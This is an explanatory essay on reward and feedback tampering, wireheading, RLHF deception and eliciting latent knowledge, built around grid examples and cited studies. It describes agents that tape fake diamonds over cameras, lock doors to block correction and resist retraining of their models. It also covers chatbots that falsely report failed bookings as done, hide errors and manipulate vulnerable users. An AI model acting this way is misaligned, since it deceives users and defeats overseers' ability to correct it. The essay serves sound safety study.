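Averaged over both cases, the tampering agent observes 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 but delivers only 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.0. An honest agent both observes and delivers 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. Anyone monitoring the observed reward would conclude that the tampering agent was better.

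The result does not depend much on diamonds being so rare. Suppose each attempt at a diamond succeeds with probability p and the agent has n actions. Honest work on diamonds earns pn, while asking the fool and then gathering rocks earns n − 1, so the fool is worth a visit whenever

p < 1 − 1/n.

With two actions, the agent does better by asking the fool only if p is below 0.5. With ten actions, even an agent that would succeed at 89% of its attempts on diamonds does better by asking. Changing the task uses one step but raises the expected reward at every later step, so in a long episode the agent has a reason to change it even if the replacement is only slightly easier.

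The naive reward model makes this possible. A Bayesian learner with an accurate model of the fool's behavior would not update on his answer, since he says "rock" whatever the user wants.

### The same choice for current-reward-function agents

In the diamond case, the expert's report has set Θ_1 to "diamond" by the time the agent chooses its first action. Both kinds of current-reward-function agent score every later state with Θ_1, so a rock scores 0 even if the fool has since said "rock". Asking the fool and then gathering a rock therefore scores 0, while trying for diamonds twice scores 0.5.

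Neither variant asks the fool, but their reasons differ slightly. The TI-considering agent predicts that if it asks, its later self will gather a rock, so asking is worth exactly 0. The TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would keep gathering diamonds whatever the fool said, so asking only wastes a step and is worth at most 0.25 with the one attempt that remains. Each agent observes and delivers a reward of 0.5 when the user wants diamonds and 2 when he wants rocks, an average of 1.25. Both observe less reward than the standard agent but deliver more of what the user asked for.

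So the variants are equally good on this test. But the test starts with correct feedback, and it is easy to mistake preserving correct feedback for good behaviour. Suppose instead that the user wants diamonds but the reward model starts with "rock". The agent takes three actions. After the first, the expert will walk in and say "diamond" unless the agent used that action to lock the door.

| | Lock the door, then gather | Start gathering at once |
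|---|---|---|
| TI-considering agent's score | 2 | 1 |
| TI-ignoring agent's score | 2 | 3 |
| Intended reward | 0 | 0.5 |

The TI-considering agent locks the door because doing so yields two rocks under its current reward function. If it left the door unlocked, it would get only one rock before the expert arrived and caused it to gather diamonds, which its current function does not value. The TI-ignoring agent expects to gather three rocks, so it does not spend a step locking the door. The expert then comes in, the reward parameter changes, and the agent looks for diamonds from then on.

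The TI-considering agent may lock the door without being sure what the expert will say. If it assigns probability q to a correction and has n actions, it locks the door when q > 1/(n − 1). This threshold is one half for three actions and 1% for 101 actions.

In the diagram, the motive follows the path A_1 → S_2 → D_2 → A_2 → S_3 → reward, where Θ_1 determines the reward. Everitt and Hutter describe a version in which the expert and the fool both chase the agent around the grid to give their opinions. The TI-considering agent runs from both. Once either one catches it, it runs only from the other.

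The two researchers saw a real choice between the variants when the reward function was finished, because the TI-considering agent's protectiveness also guards against accidents. They see no such choice when the reward function is still being learned, because it is supposed to change and an agent that resists the change defeats the purpose of the feedback. They claim that TI-considering agents may have an incentive to tamper with feedback and that TI-ignoring agents have none.

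An agent with no incentive to tamper with its feedback can still end up with corrupted feedback by accident. If the fool stands on the shortest path to the diamonds, the TI-ignoring agent walks past him, hears "rock", and gathers rocks from then on. In the original grid, the agent may wander until it meets the fool or the expert by chance, and it usually ends up with the right objective only because the expert is easier to run into. Everitt and Hutter therefore advise designers to make correct feedback much more likely than incorrect feedback. The agent might also cut off the feedback altogether, for instance by knocking over the terminal the user types into, and it would have no reason to set the terminal upright again.

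They propose prioritizing the reward model's training over the policy's, so that the reward model always penalizes plans that would take effective control away from the user. This is demanding because the reward model has to recognize a loss of control in plans nobody has carried out yet, and has to do so early on, when it has seen the least feedback. They mention recursive reward modelling as one way to help. It gives the user a team of previously trained helper agents, which should make the user better at training the reward model and harder to disempower.

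The guarantee for TI-ignoring agents also assumes that the reward function is private, meaning that its setting affects the world only through the agent's choices. Human feedback often breaks this assumption. A user who is annoyed enough to give a robot negative feedback may also switch it off or lock away the diamonds. The robot then has a reason, under its current reward function, to keep the user pleased.

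### Easy and hard wireheading

Wireheading is an older name for an agent taking control of its own reward. Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* restates his division of wireheading into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is that standard reinforcement learners have a reason to hack whatever supplies their reward. An "observation-utility" agent, which corresponds to a current-reward-function agent, does not have this problem. The hard problem remains for such an agent when its function is supposed to capture how much a human likes the plan, because somebody has to define "how much the human likes it", and the agent can usually manipulate whatever the definition refers to.

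Everitt, in his own terms, equates Demski's easy problem with reward function tampering and the hard problem with feedback tampering. He thinks input tampering fits neither.

Feedback tampering does not match the hard problem exactly. In the expert-and-fool example, the feedback names an object and the learned function then scores objects, so holding that function fixed removes the fool's appeal. But suppose the model has learned from its feedback that a good state is one in which the user is pleased. Everitt and Hutter imagine an agent that invents a drug which makes people happy and likely to approve of anything. A TI-ignoring agent with the "pleased user" function would hand out this drug without needing the function to change, because a drugged and contented user already scores highly under the current one. One could call this reward gaming, because "pleased" was a poor thing to reward,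 but it is still the case Demski is worried about, and neither variant of the agent avoids it.

Demski describes one response, the approval-directed agent, which maximizes human approval of each action and does not plan to increase overall approval. The difficulties, he writes, are that this approach requires trusting the learned model of human approval, and that an agent that does not plan ahead may be unable to compete with agents that do.

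### People who see only part of the work

Even if no one has influenced a person's values, he can also give misleading feedback because he did not see what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method for fine-tuning chatbots. In RLHF, people compare examples of behaviour, and the system learns a reward function from their choices.

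The standard theory assumes that people see everything. If s and s′ are two sequences of states and G is the true total reward of each, a person prefers s with probability

σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. With enough comparisons, the differences in G can be worked out exactly, and the learned function has the same optimal policy as the true one.

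Lang and colleagues change one part of this setup by letting the person see only observations of each sequence, from which he forms a belief about the underlying states. He compares the sequences by the total reward he expects given that belief. A system that applies the standard theory to his choices will learn a different function, G_obs, which measures how good a sequence looks to someone with his view of it, and training will maximize G_obs.

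Their example is an assistant that installs software by typing commands and can redirect error messages so that they never reach the screen. A user who sees a clean log cannot tell whether the assistant left the system alone or tried, failed and hid the failure. Suppose, for illustration, that an untouched system is worth 0, a failed installation with a visible error −1, and a failed installation with a hidden error −2, since it will take longer to repair. If the user believes with probability u that a clean log means an untouched system, he values it at −2(1 − u), which is higher than −1 whenever u is above one half. At u = 0.9 he values the clean log at −0.2, so the learned reward function ranks the hidden failure well above the visible one, although it is twice as bad.

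The user in this example has reasonable beliefs and reports his preferences faithfully. As Lang and colleagues point out, he would give correct feedback if he knew the assistant's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about its consequences, but nobody rating a new system meets those conditions.

They prove that if the same state always produces the same observation, a policy that maximizes G_obs and is worse than the truly optimal policy must fail in at least one of two ways. In deceptive inflation, it appears to earn more reward than it does, as with the hidden errors. In overjustification, it gives up reward to make a good impression, as in their second example, where an assistant clutters its output with verbose logs. Overjustification tends to get less attention because nobody is misled into accepting bad work, but the user still gets a worse result when the agent spends its effort on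 showing that the result is good.

Current-reward-function optimization prevents neither failure. Once the model has learned to give clean logs higher reward, the agent's current reward function does too, and both variants will hide errors as long as that function is in use. A TI-considering agent might also keep the user from discovering the hidden errors, because the discovery would change his feedback.

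A learning system can correct for people's limited view of the work if it is given an exact model of what they see and what they believe on seeing each observation. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers the true total reward up to a constant. In other realistic cases, several very different reward functions fit the same feedback equally well, and the resulting policy can be arbitrarily bad. Their experiments with the correction are a proof of concept, and designers would rarely know enough about a person's beliefs to use it.

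In earlier research on learning from human feedback, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to position itself so that it only looked to the human judge as if it was holding the object. Everitt and Hutter classify this as input tampering because the judge is part of the reward process and the hand misleads them. If the judge's feedback also trains the reward function, this is also feedback tampering. The overlap is probably unavoidable when people both observe the agent's behavior and train the reward function.

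### Preferences that move

The discussion so far has assumed that what the user wants stays fixed and that bad feedback misreports it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that it stays fixed. In the paper's model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, the parameter θ stands for the user's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change θ as well as the state of the world. Because θ can change, there may be no single intended reward function for the agent to optimize.

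In their main example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. In his natural state Bob dislikes this, and the first exposure earns −100. But the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each further exposure at +100. Count doing nothing in his natural state as 0. Over H steps, influencing Bob earns

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2),

which is positive for any horizon longer than two steps. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will therefore convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on engagement have an objective of this kind. It is also the standard agent's objective from the grid, with Bob's mind in place of the tile.

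The obvious fix is to score everything by Bob's initial preferences. This is close to current-reward-function optimization, and Carroll and colleagues cite work by Everitt and his coauthors as an example of the approach. It works if Bob starts in his natural state, since the system then leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, the highest-scoring policy is to keep feeding him conspiracies. If he drifted back to his natural state by chance, the system would convert him again, against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the reward model periodically may not help, because people tend to ask for more of whatever has kept them in their current state of mind.

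Scoring by initial preferences can also push a person away from those preferences. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that maximizes reward by his initial preferences encourages him to write, and keeps doing so even after he becomes a poet and rates his life at −10 per step.

Current-reward-function agents differ from this in that they update the function at each step. A TI-ignoring assistant would encourage Derek to become a poet, then at the next step score its options by his new aversion and change course. If Bob drifted back to his natural state, it would stop showing him conspiracies. This is better than steering people back to what they wanted on the first day. But if Bob was already converted, the assistant would keep showing him conspiracies because he wants them, and they would keep him converted without the agent aiming at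 that. A TI-considering agent would aim to keep him converted, since a change in Bob's mind would change what it pursues later.

Everitt and Hutter's claim that TI-ignoring agents have no incentive to tamper with feedback still holds. Carroll and colleagues use a broader notion, under which an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently from how they would have developed had the system done nothing. Derek's case counts even though his change of heart is a side effect that brings the agent no reward. The narrow notion matters more to designers worried that the agent will look for ways to change people, and the broad one to designers worried that people will end up changed, whether or not the agent seeks it.

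Shortening the horizon stopped the box-pushing agent in the previous section from blocking its camera, but it has mixed effects here. With a horizon of one or two steps, converting Bob is not worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove for a simple class of cases that a long enough horizon always makes influence worthwhile if it raises people's long-run average reward above what is possible without it. But some influence is attractive only over short horizons. Clickbait gets an immediate click and makes users trust the recommendations less later, and a one-step planner ignores that loss of trust.

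Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each one either leaves some undesirable influence in place or makes the system too cautious to be useful. One of their own proposals accepts a policy only if every possible version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. For Bob, the person in their example, the only policy that passes is doing nothing. The formal structure cannot settle which influence is acceptable either, because the example can be retold with the same numbers so that the influence looks like education, and readers' intuitions about it reverse. Carroll and colleagues do not treat the problem as hopeless, since people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of how to account for changing selves. I think that is right about people who know each other well, but it is less reassuring for a system that talks to millions of strangers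 and is trained on their reactions.

### Language models trained on thumbs-up

Companies that run chatbots get ratings from their users for free and have commercial reasons to train on them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what such training would do. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that predates the current generation and already had safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version of the chatbot, labelled the especially good and bad ones with a simulated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and trained on the labels with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that uses single ratings rather than comparisons. They repeated this until the reward levelled off.

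The conversations covered four kinds of situation, divided into 28 sub-environments with about 128,000 different openings. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful desire, such as returning to drugs. In the second, they asked the chatbot to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. In the third, they asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and in the fourth, they asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

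Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in every setting and grew more extreme as training continued. The therapy chatbot encouraged violence and drug use when users wanted it to. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had gone through, which users could not check because they did not see the tool. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The advice chatbot learned to leave out the dangers, and the political chatbot agreed with any view, however extreme.

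Current-reward-function optimization seems like it could have helped only with the users who were undecided about a harmful act. The chatbot's influence on their choice raised their later ratings, and judging the conversation by their original preferences might have removed the gain. Williams and colleagues did not test this, and they concede that their simulation of those users was unrealistic. The therapy and political users already wanted encouragement or agreement when the conversation began, so scoring by their preferences at that point would reward the same answers. The booking users were misinformed, which is the problem Lang and colleagues describe, and a fixed reward function would not reveal the failed booking.

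In the therapy setting they also tested what happens when most users give sensible feedback. They gave some simulated users a background that suggested gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, and gave the rest a more independent one. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognize them from these cues and encouraged their harmful desires, while behaving properly with everyone else.

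Even a small minority of vulnerable users is enough for training to encourage harmful answers. If 2% of users are vulnerable, and a harmful answer gains 1 point with them and loses 1 with anyone else, giving it to everybody changes the average score by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training discourages it. But giving it only to vulnerable users changes the average by +0.02, so training encourages that. The rarity of vulnerable users does little to protect them, and it makes the problem harder to find. Somebody who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

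The main weakness of this evidence is that the users were simulated. The researchers designed some of them to reward harmful answers, so the experiment does not show how many such people exist or how clearly real users reveal their vulnerability. It does show that ordinary training can find and exploit such users, even when the model explores only through random variation in its answers. The researchers got similar results in preliminary tests with another training method, and they expect stronger optimizers to make the manipulation more effective. They also cite concurrent work by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead outside annotators on factual and coding questions, so the problem extends beyond users rating their own conversations.

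The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing safety data into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but in some settings the chatbot learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and occasionally scored better. When the researchers gave the trained models a hidden scratchpad to reason in, some of the reasoning looked like deliberate strategy, but more often the models argued that the behaviour training had rewarded was good for the user.

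## Rewards computed from the agent's beliefs about the world

An agent that has taped fake diamonds over its camera lens knows that they are fake. In the taped-camera grid, the agent planned this using an accurate forecast of where the real diamond was. The reward function counted the diamonds in the camera image and did not use that forecast.

Designers could instead compute reward from the agent's estimate of the world and use observations only to keep that estimate accurate. Bill Hibbard proposed this in *Model-based Utility Functions* as an answer to Ring and Orseau's delusion box, a device that lets an agent write its own observations.

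### Hibbard's two steps

Hibbard started from introspection. He cared about his dogs' happiness. They were out of sight and silent, so he concluded that they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He based this on his mental model of the house, and he would avoid any delusion that made the model wrong about the dogs. A film on television also gives him false observations, but he knows that it is make-believe and keeps it out of his model of the real world.

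His agent works in two steps. From its history h of actions and observations, it first infers a model q of the environment. It picks the program that maximizes P(h | q) × ρ(q), where P(h | q) measures how well the program explains the history and ρ(q) is a prior that favours short programs. It then computes utility from the internal states z that the model passes through. The agent is usually unsure which states occurred, so it averages over them:

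u(h) = the sum over z of P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z).

The history must include the agent's actions. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent had a utility function over observations alone, so convincing fake observations gave it as much utility as real ones. Hibbard's agent also has a record of the actions it took to fake them, and its model takes that record into account.

The designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they cannot refer to the model's variables directly. Hibbard has them write a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", which a procedure later matches to some structure in the learned model. For a game like chess, they can skip this step and program the model themselves. If they know nothing about the environment, they cannot define a model-based utility function. Hibbard thinks other designs have trouble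 in that case too, because a reward signal accurate enough to guide the agent already amounts to substantial knowledge about the environment.

### The two examples and the missing proof

Hibbard argued his case with two tiny environments. The first contains three switches, s, r and v, each either true or false. At every step, r takes the old value of s, v takes the old value of r, and s becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true. With probability 0.01, s takes the opposite value instead. Without these errors, the switches repeat a cycle of seven settings, or stay unchanged if all three are false. The agent sees s and v, and earns 1 at each step if its guess matches r, which it cannot see. It can also turn on a delusion box that replaces both readings with values the agent chooses.

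With a clear view, the agent always knows r, because r is the value s had one step earlier. With the box on, it has to extrapolate from its last true reading. The chance that no slip has occurred after k steps is 0.99^k, which is about 90% after 10 steps and 37% after 100. In the long run, its guesses become no better than coin flips. Fake readings don't raise its utility, because utility depends on r. Hibbard proved that this agent leaves the box off.

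In the second environment, the agent has to predict the value of a switch it can see. The switch is set to a random value every four steps, so the agent can predict it on three steps out of four and earns an average of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875 per step. It earns an average of 0.5 per step if it keeps the box on.

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples are not a proof about a broad class of agents. He argues more generally that an agent must sharpen its probabilities to raise its utility, and that it needs accurate observations to do so. This fits his examples well because both reward the agent directly for knowing something, whereas an agent that wants diamonds in a goal area benefits from knowledge only when it helps deliver them. Hibbard also notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model places no extra value on further observation.

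Hibbard did not prove that the agent would learn the right model. For the first example, he wrote a short program that tested 1,458 candidate models of the simplest possible form, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. But the random slips might line up by coincidence with the agent's actions, and the agent would then learn that its actions cause them. Hibbard considers this very unlikely after long training. He also assumes that the specification will pick out the right variable. "The environment variable that is not observed" identifies r only because exactly one switch is hidden. In a larger model, a specification may match several structures or none, and Hibbard leaves the matching to algorithms he does not describe.

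### The causal version, step by step

Everitt and Hutter combine Hibbard's idea with current-reward-function optimization. At time t, the agent does the following:

1. It infers the present state of the world from all its past actions and observations, using its predictive model. If it is uncertain, the result is a belief state, B_t, such as a probability for each possible layout of the grid.
2. For each candidate policy, it uses the same model to simulate the actions, the states they lead to and the observations that would arrive.
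3. It scores every simulated step with the reward function in force now, and adds up the scores.
4. It takes the first action of the policy with the highest total, then starts again at the next step.

In the 2019 version, step 3 scores the simulated states, S_k. In the 2021 revision, it scores the belief states, B_k, that the agent would hold at those steps. An agent that tapes its lens can run the same procedure but score the simulated observations, O_k, instead.

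The 2019 diagram represents the agent's point of view, so each node stands for the agent's beliefs about that variable. The states have arrows to the rewards, but the observations have arrows only to the agent's actions. This removes the path A_1 → Θ^O_2 → O_2 → R_2, which made it worthwhile to put tape on the camera. Another path from the camera to reward remains, Θ^O_2 → O_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3, but it runs through the agent's next action. Because observations inform the agent's beliefs and no longer directly cause reward, the agent's only reason to influence the camera is to make it more informative, for example by wiping a dirty lens or switching on a light.

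An agent that plans over belief states can still tamper with its reward if it maximizes the reward it receives. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that such an agent rewires its reward if doing so guarantees a high enough reward at every later step. The proof also works for an agent that plans over complete histories.

### The taped camera again

The earlier calculation assumed that the honest plan takes 2 steps and the tampering plan 8. With 20 steps in the episode, the scores are now:

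| Plan | Scored on observations | Scored on beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the diamond, then stop | 18 | 18 |
| Tape on four fakes, then stand in the goal area | 48 | 0 |

At each of the last 12 steps of the tampering plan, the agent predicts four pictures of diamonds on its lens and no diamond in the goal area. The reward function receives the prediction about the goal area and returns 0. Lengthening the episode therefore no longer helps the tampering plan, whereas each added step increased its lead when the reward was computed from observations.

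The agent has no motive either to tape its lens or to avoid taping it. If it delivers the diamond and then wanders over the tile that adds fakes, it still believes that the diamond is in the goal area, so its total is still 18. This is Hibbard's deterministic case, since nothing in the grid moves by itself and the agent no longer needs its view.

The score of 0 also depends on which part of the belief state the reward function uses. To predict its own camera images, the agent must represent the fakes on the lens as well as the real diamond. If the designers attach reward to the part that represents diamonds in view, the tampering plan scores 48 again, even though the agent is never deceived. Everitt and Hutter warn that there may be no clear boundary between the two parts, either in the environment or in the agent's representation of it.

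Everitt and Hutter (2016) had already made a version of this point against Hibbard in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. They split the state into an inner state, such as the position on a chessboard, and a delusion function, which describes what the agent has done to its sensors. Some utility functions depend on the delusion function and directly reward self-delusion. To rule these out, designers need to know how the agent represents the two parts, which is very hard if the representation is a neural network they cannot interpret.

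### Rewarding states or rewarding confidence

Scoring the agent's beliefs instead of states can bring back the motive to cover the camera. In the 2021 diagrams, observations still affect the belief states, which affect the rewards, so the argument from the 2019 diagram does not apply to them.

Suppose that one step is left and the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the diamond is in the goal area. If it looks, it will be certain either way. The score then depends on how the reward function turns confidence into reward:

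| Reward function | Expected score if the agent looks | Score if it does not look |
|---|---|---|
| The probability itself | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 if the probability is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 if the probability is above 0.95, otherwise 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

In the first row, looking makes no difference, because a consistent agent's current belief equals the average of the beliefs it expects to hold after looking. Scoring simulated states always gives this result. In the second row, the agent does better by not looking, even though its model is accurate and nobody has tampered with anything. In the third row, it has a reason to look.

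With more steps left, the agent would also have a practical reason to look, since it could fetch a missing diamond. Still, designers who want to score beliefs would be wise to demand strong evidence. Everitt and Hutter similarly suggest that the reward function need only give reward when it is clear that the task is done.

### When the predictive model changes

When reward is computed from the agent's beliefs, the agent's predictive model becomes part of its objective, because the reward function takes a string of numbers whose meaning depends on the model that produced them.

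In an example from Everitt and Hutter, one predictive model represents 90% confidence that the world is in state 1, rather than state 2, as (0.9, 0.1), and a second model represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose the designers want state 1 and wrote a reward function that subtracts the second number from the first. The belief scores 0.8 with the first model and −0.8 with the second. After a switch from the first model to the second, the agent would work to bring about state 2, even though the world, the agent's confidence and the reward function have not changed. Tampering by the agent could cause such a switch, but so could ordinary further training.

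The agent's aims can therefore be inconsistent over time even if nobody changes Θ. As with a changing reward function, designers can choose whether the agent plans for this inconsistency.

A TI-considering agent predicts that its later self will act on beliefs from a later model. If Θ^PM_t is the predictive model in use at time t, the path A_1 → Θ^PM_2 → A_2 → B_3 → R_3 gives the agent a possible motive to preserve its present model. Here B_3 is the belief at time 3 as the present model would represent it. Everitt and Hutter make this claim for TI-considering agents, assuming a fixed reward function. The motive is awkward because designers normally want to keep training the model, and the agent may resist.

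If the agent can also change its reward function, it could instead accept the new model and swap the two terms in the reward function to match. This would preserve its goal exactly, but designers who noticed the edit could not easily distinguish it from reward function tampering.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present model would produce all its later beliefs and guide all its later actions. Designers can also make it assume that its later selves will not treat later models as evidence about the world. Otherwise, the agent might influence training to get the evidence that a model trained on more data carries. With both assumptions, no path through Θ^PM_2 leads to a reward, so the agent has no instrumental goal to influence the model.

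Everitt and Hutter's claim about TI-ignoring agents holds if the reward function is fixed and the model is private, meaning that the model and the belief states affect the world only through the agent's actions. Monitoring could make the model no longer private. If engineers inspect the agent's belief states and shut it down when they find something alarming, those states affect the world without the agent acting, and the agent may have a reason to change them.

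Both designs score future beliefs as the present model would represent them. If the agent at time 1 instead scored B_3 as the later model would represent it, the path A_1 → Θ^PM_2 → B_3 → R_3 would be open, and the agent could earn the maximum reward by switching to a model that represents every belief as (1, 0). This works like flipping the rock tile, except that the agent changes its own encoding instead of the reward function.

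A TI-ignoring agent neither causes nor prevents a reversed encoding. If retraining swaps the two numbers, the agent pursues the wrong state from then on. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and Hutter suggest online reward modelling, so that people keep correcting the reward function as the agent's representation changes. The reward function then depends on human feedback again, which the agent may be able to influence.

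Hibbard's specifications offer another way to handle the problem, since the agent can match "John Smith is healthy" to its model again each time the model changes. His later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states that a model-based utility function must depend on the entire history, because the learned model does. A working matching procedure would detect the swapped numbers. But it would have to succeed after every update, and an agent that could influence the matching would have a new way to change its objective.

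Hibbard has a proof that an agent will not rewrite its utility function, but he argues that the agent can still improve its predictive model. He reasons that the agent cannot use its existing model to judge in advance whether a new one would be more accurate, so it has to learn the better model from its history. The update is therefore part of learning and not something the agent chooses. However, his proof assumes that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program, and an agent on an ordinary computer may be able to interfere with its own training.

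### Editing beliefs and memory

An agent whose reward depends on its beliefs might seem to have a reason to change those beliefs. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, an experience machine offers a person the most pleasant delusions but leaves them useless in the real world. Everitt and Hutter (2016) say that a reinforcement-learning agent would enter the machine, but an agent with a utility function over states would not.

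The 2019 paper gives the reason in more detail. An agent can affect its beliefs about a future state by changing that state, or by changing only the beliefs. But its action now can alter only the beliefs of its later selves, and it chooses the action with the beliefs it has now. Suppose the taped-camera grid also had a tile, two steps away, that made the agent believe there were four diamonds in the goal area. Over 20 steps:

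| Plan | Scored by present beliefs about later states | Scored by the later beliefs themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the diamond | 18 | 18 |
| Visit the belief-changing tile, then stop | 0 | 72 |

In the first column, the agent predicts that the goal area will be empty even though it will believe otherwise, so it gives the plan no credit. Everitt and Hutter conclude that none of the agents in their 2019 paper has an incentive to tamper with its beliefs. In a footnote, they describe how to build one that does. Its designers would replace the predicted states with predictions of the agent's future mental states, and assign reward to the beliefs they contain. The second column shows the result if the agent can alter the model that forms those beliefs.

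The same reasoning covers memory. Let I_t be the agent's record of past observations, actions and rewards at time t. In the 2019 diagram, the only path from I_2 to R_3 runs through the agent's own action, A_2, so the agent's only possible motive for changing the record is to make it more informative, not to make its next self forget an inconvenient fact and so expect more reward. The diagram covers many kinds of belief tampering, but not all, because an influence diagram already represents the agent's beliefs and would have to contain itself to show them in full.

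Agents trained with learned models often find policies that look excellent in the model and fail in the real environment, which seems to conflict with this conclusion. Everitt and Hutter answer that their claim is about the policy search and the predictive model together. If only the policy search counts as the agent, the model is part of its environment, and the agent may well have an incentive to exploit the model's errors. Everitt and Hutter expect this failure to be relatively benign, since an agent that pursues imaginary rewards usually gets nothing done. That is plausible when the errors are large. But an agent whose model is wrong only about whether the task is finished would still be capable, and it would stop too early or competently do the wrong thing.

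### History-based rewards

The reward function could also use the agent's whole history of actions and observations directly. Everitt and Hutter's rule for the taped-camera grid does this, rewarding the agent only for going up, right and then stopping. Such a function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task, but designers who could write it could program the policy instead. A reliable policy may not exist in a random or unfamiliar environment, where the agent needs informative observations to do the task.

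More useful history-based functions are possible. In the grid, the designers could count the agent's visits to the tile that adds fake diamonds and withhold reward while any fakes are on the lens. The agent could then find its own way to deliver the diamond. This works only because the designers know about the tile. For a robot in a warehouse, they would have to anticipate every way of misleading the camera and recognize each one from the record.

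A belief-based function leaves that work to the agent, whose predictive model has to keep track of the tape anyway to predict the next image. A belief state contains no information that the history lacks, so a history-based function can capture any task that a belief-based function can. Belief states are shorter than histories and contain what the agent uses to plan, but the designers have to interpret them. Everitt and Hutter leave it to experiments to determine which kind of function is easier to design or train, and suggest that the best reward functions may use both beliefs and histories.

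Using history-based reward does not remove the need to protect the reward function itself. A reward function that gives 0 forever after the agent flips the rock tile would not deter a standard agent, because the flip replaces that function and the new one determines all later rewards. Current-reward-function optimization solves this problem because the agent evaluates the whole simulated history, including the flip, with the function in force before the flip. History-based reward therefore has to be combined with current-reward-function optimization, and so does belief-based reward.

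### Tasks that leave no trace in the observations

Suppose the goal area is a closed room and the agent pushes diamonds into it through a hatch. If the designers gave the agent the exact rules of the grid, it could work out that the diamonds pile up inside. If it instead learned its model by predicting observations, it would have no reason to represent the pile, because a model in which diamonds vanish at the hatch predicts every camera image just as well, as long as the agent never sees inside. With such a model, the belief states would contain no information about how much of the task is done, so no reward function could recover it from them.

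Everitt and Hutter state that, in random or unknown environments, belief-based reward requires observations that reveal progress on the task at least sometimes. The taped-camera grid meets this condition because the agent starts with a clear view and can restore it by adding a fifth fake, which removes all the fakes. A model trained to predict later images therefore predicts better if it keeps track of the real diamond behind the tape.

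If the agent can produce the missing evidence, the reward function can encourage it to do so by giving reward only when the history makes clear that the task is done. An agent that can open the hatch would then have a reason to open it and look. If the hatch never opens, the agent gets no reward, however many diamonds are in the room.

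## Whether a learned world model separates the true state from the readings

A world model trained to predict observations may track the diamonds perfectly and still be useless to the reward function, because this training does not label which part of the model represents diamonds and which part represents pictures of them.

In the taped-camera grid, let r be 1 if a real diamond is on a given tile of the goal area, and let f be 1 if a fake on the lens covers that tile. The camera shows a diamond there if either is 1. A model that stores r and f can predict every image, including the one that appears when the tape comes off. Now let u be 1 when exactly one of r and f is 1. A model that stores u and f makes identical predictions, because r can be calculated from u and f, so training on prediction gives no reason to prefer either model.

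| Situation | r | u | Camera shows a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diamond, clean lens | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real diamond, clean lens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No diamond, fake on the lens | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Real diamond, fake on the lens | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the designers search the model for a quantity that equals 1 exactly when a diamond is present, and test the candidates with a clean lens, all three columns pass. The columns differ only when there is a fake on the lens, and if the designers can't detect the fake, they have no correct labels for those cases. If the reward is attached to u or to the image, the agent then receives it for an empty goal area.

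Storing u is a contrived choice, but a neural network spreads what it has learned over thousands of numbers, and training it to predict does nothing to make any one of them correspond to a concept people have a word for.

The boundary between the state and the observation function, which Everitt and Hutter warned might be unclear, is hard to draw even by hand. A picture of a diamond taped to the lens belongs to the observation function, while a poster of a diamond on the wall of the goal area belongs to the state of the room. If someone gradually moves the poster towards the camera, it is not obvious when to reclassify it. A model that predicts images well can treat the poster at every distance as a flat object with a picture on it. The reward function would not need the boundary if it could find real diamonds in the model, since neither the poster nor the taped picture is one.

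### The guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave this problem its usual name and its standard example, the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from thieves. Given the camera's recent footage and a possible sequence of actions, a learned model predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system carries out the actions that score best.

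Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might keep the thief out, and another might let the thief swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture in front of the camera. Both sequences get the same score if the footage looks the same. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them because sophisticated plans may defeat any number of sensors. They also consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

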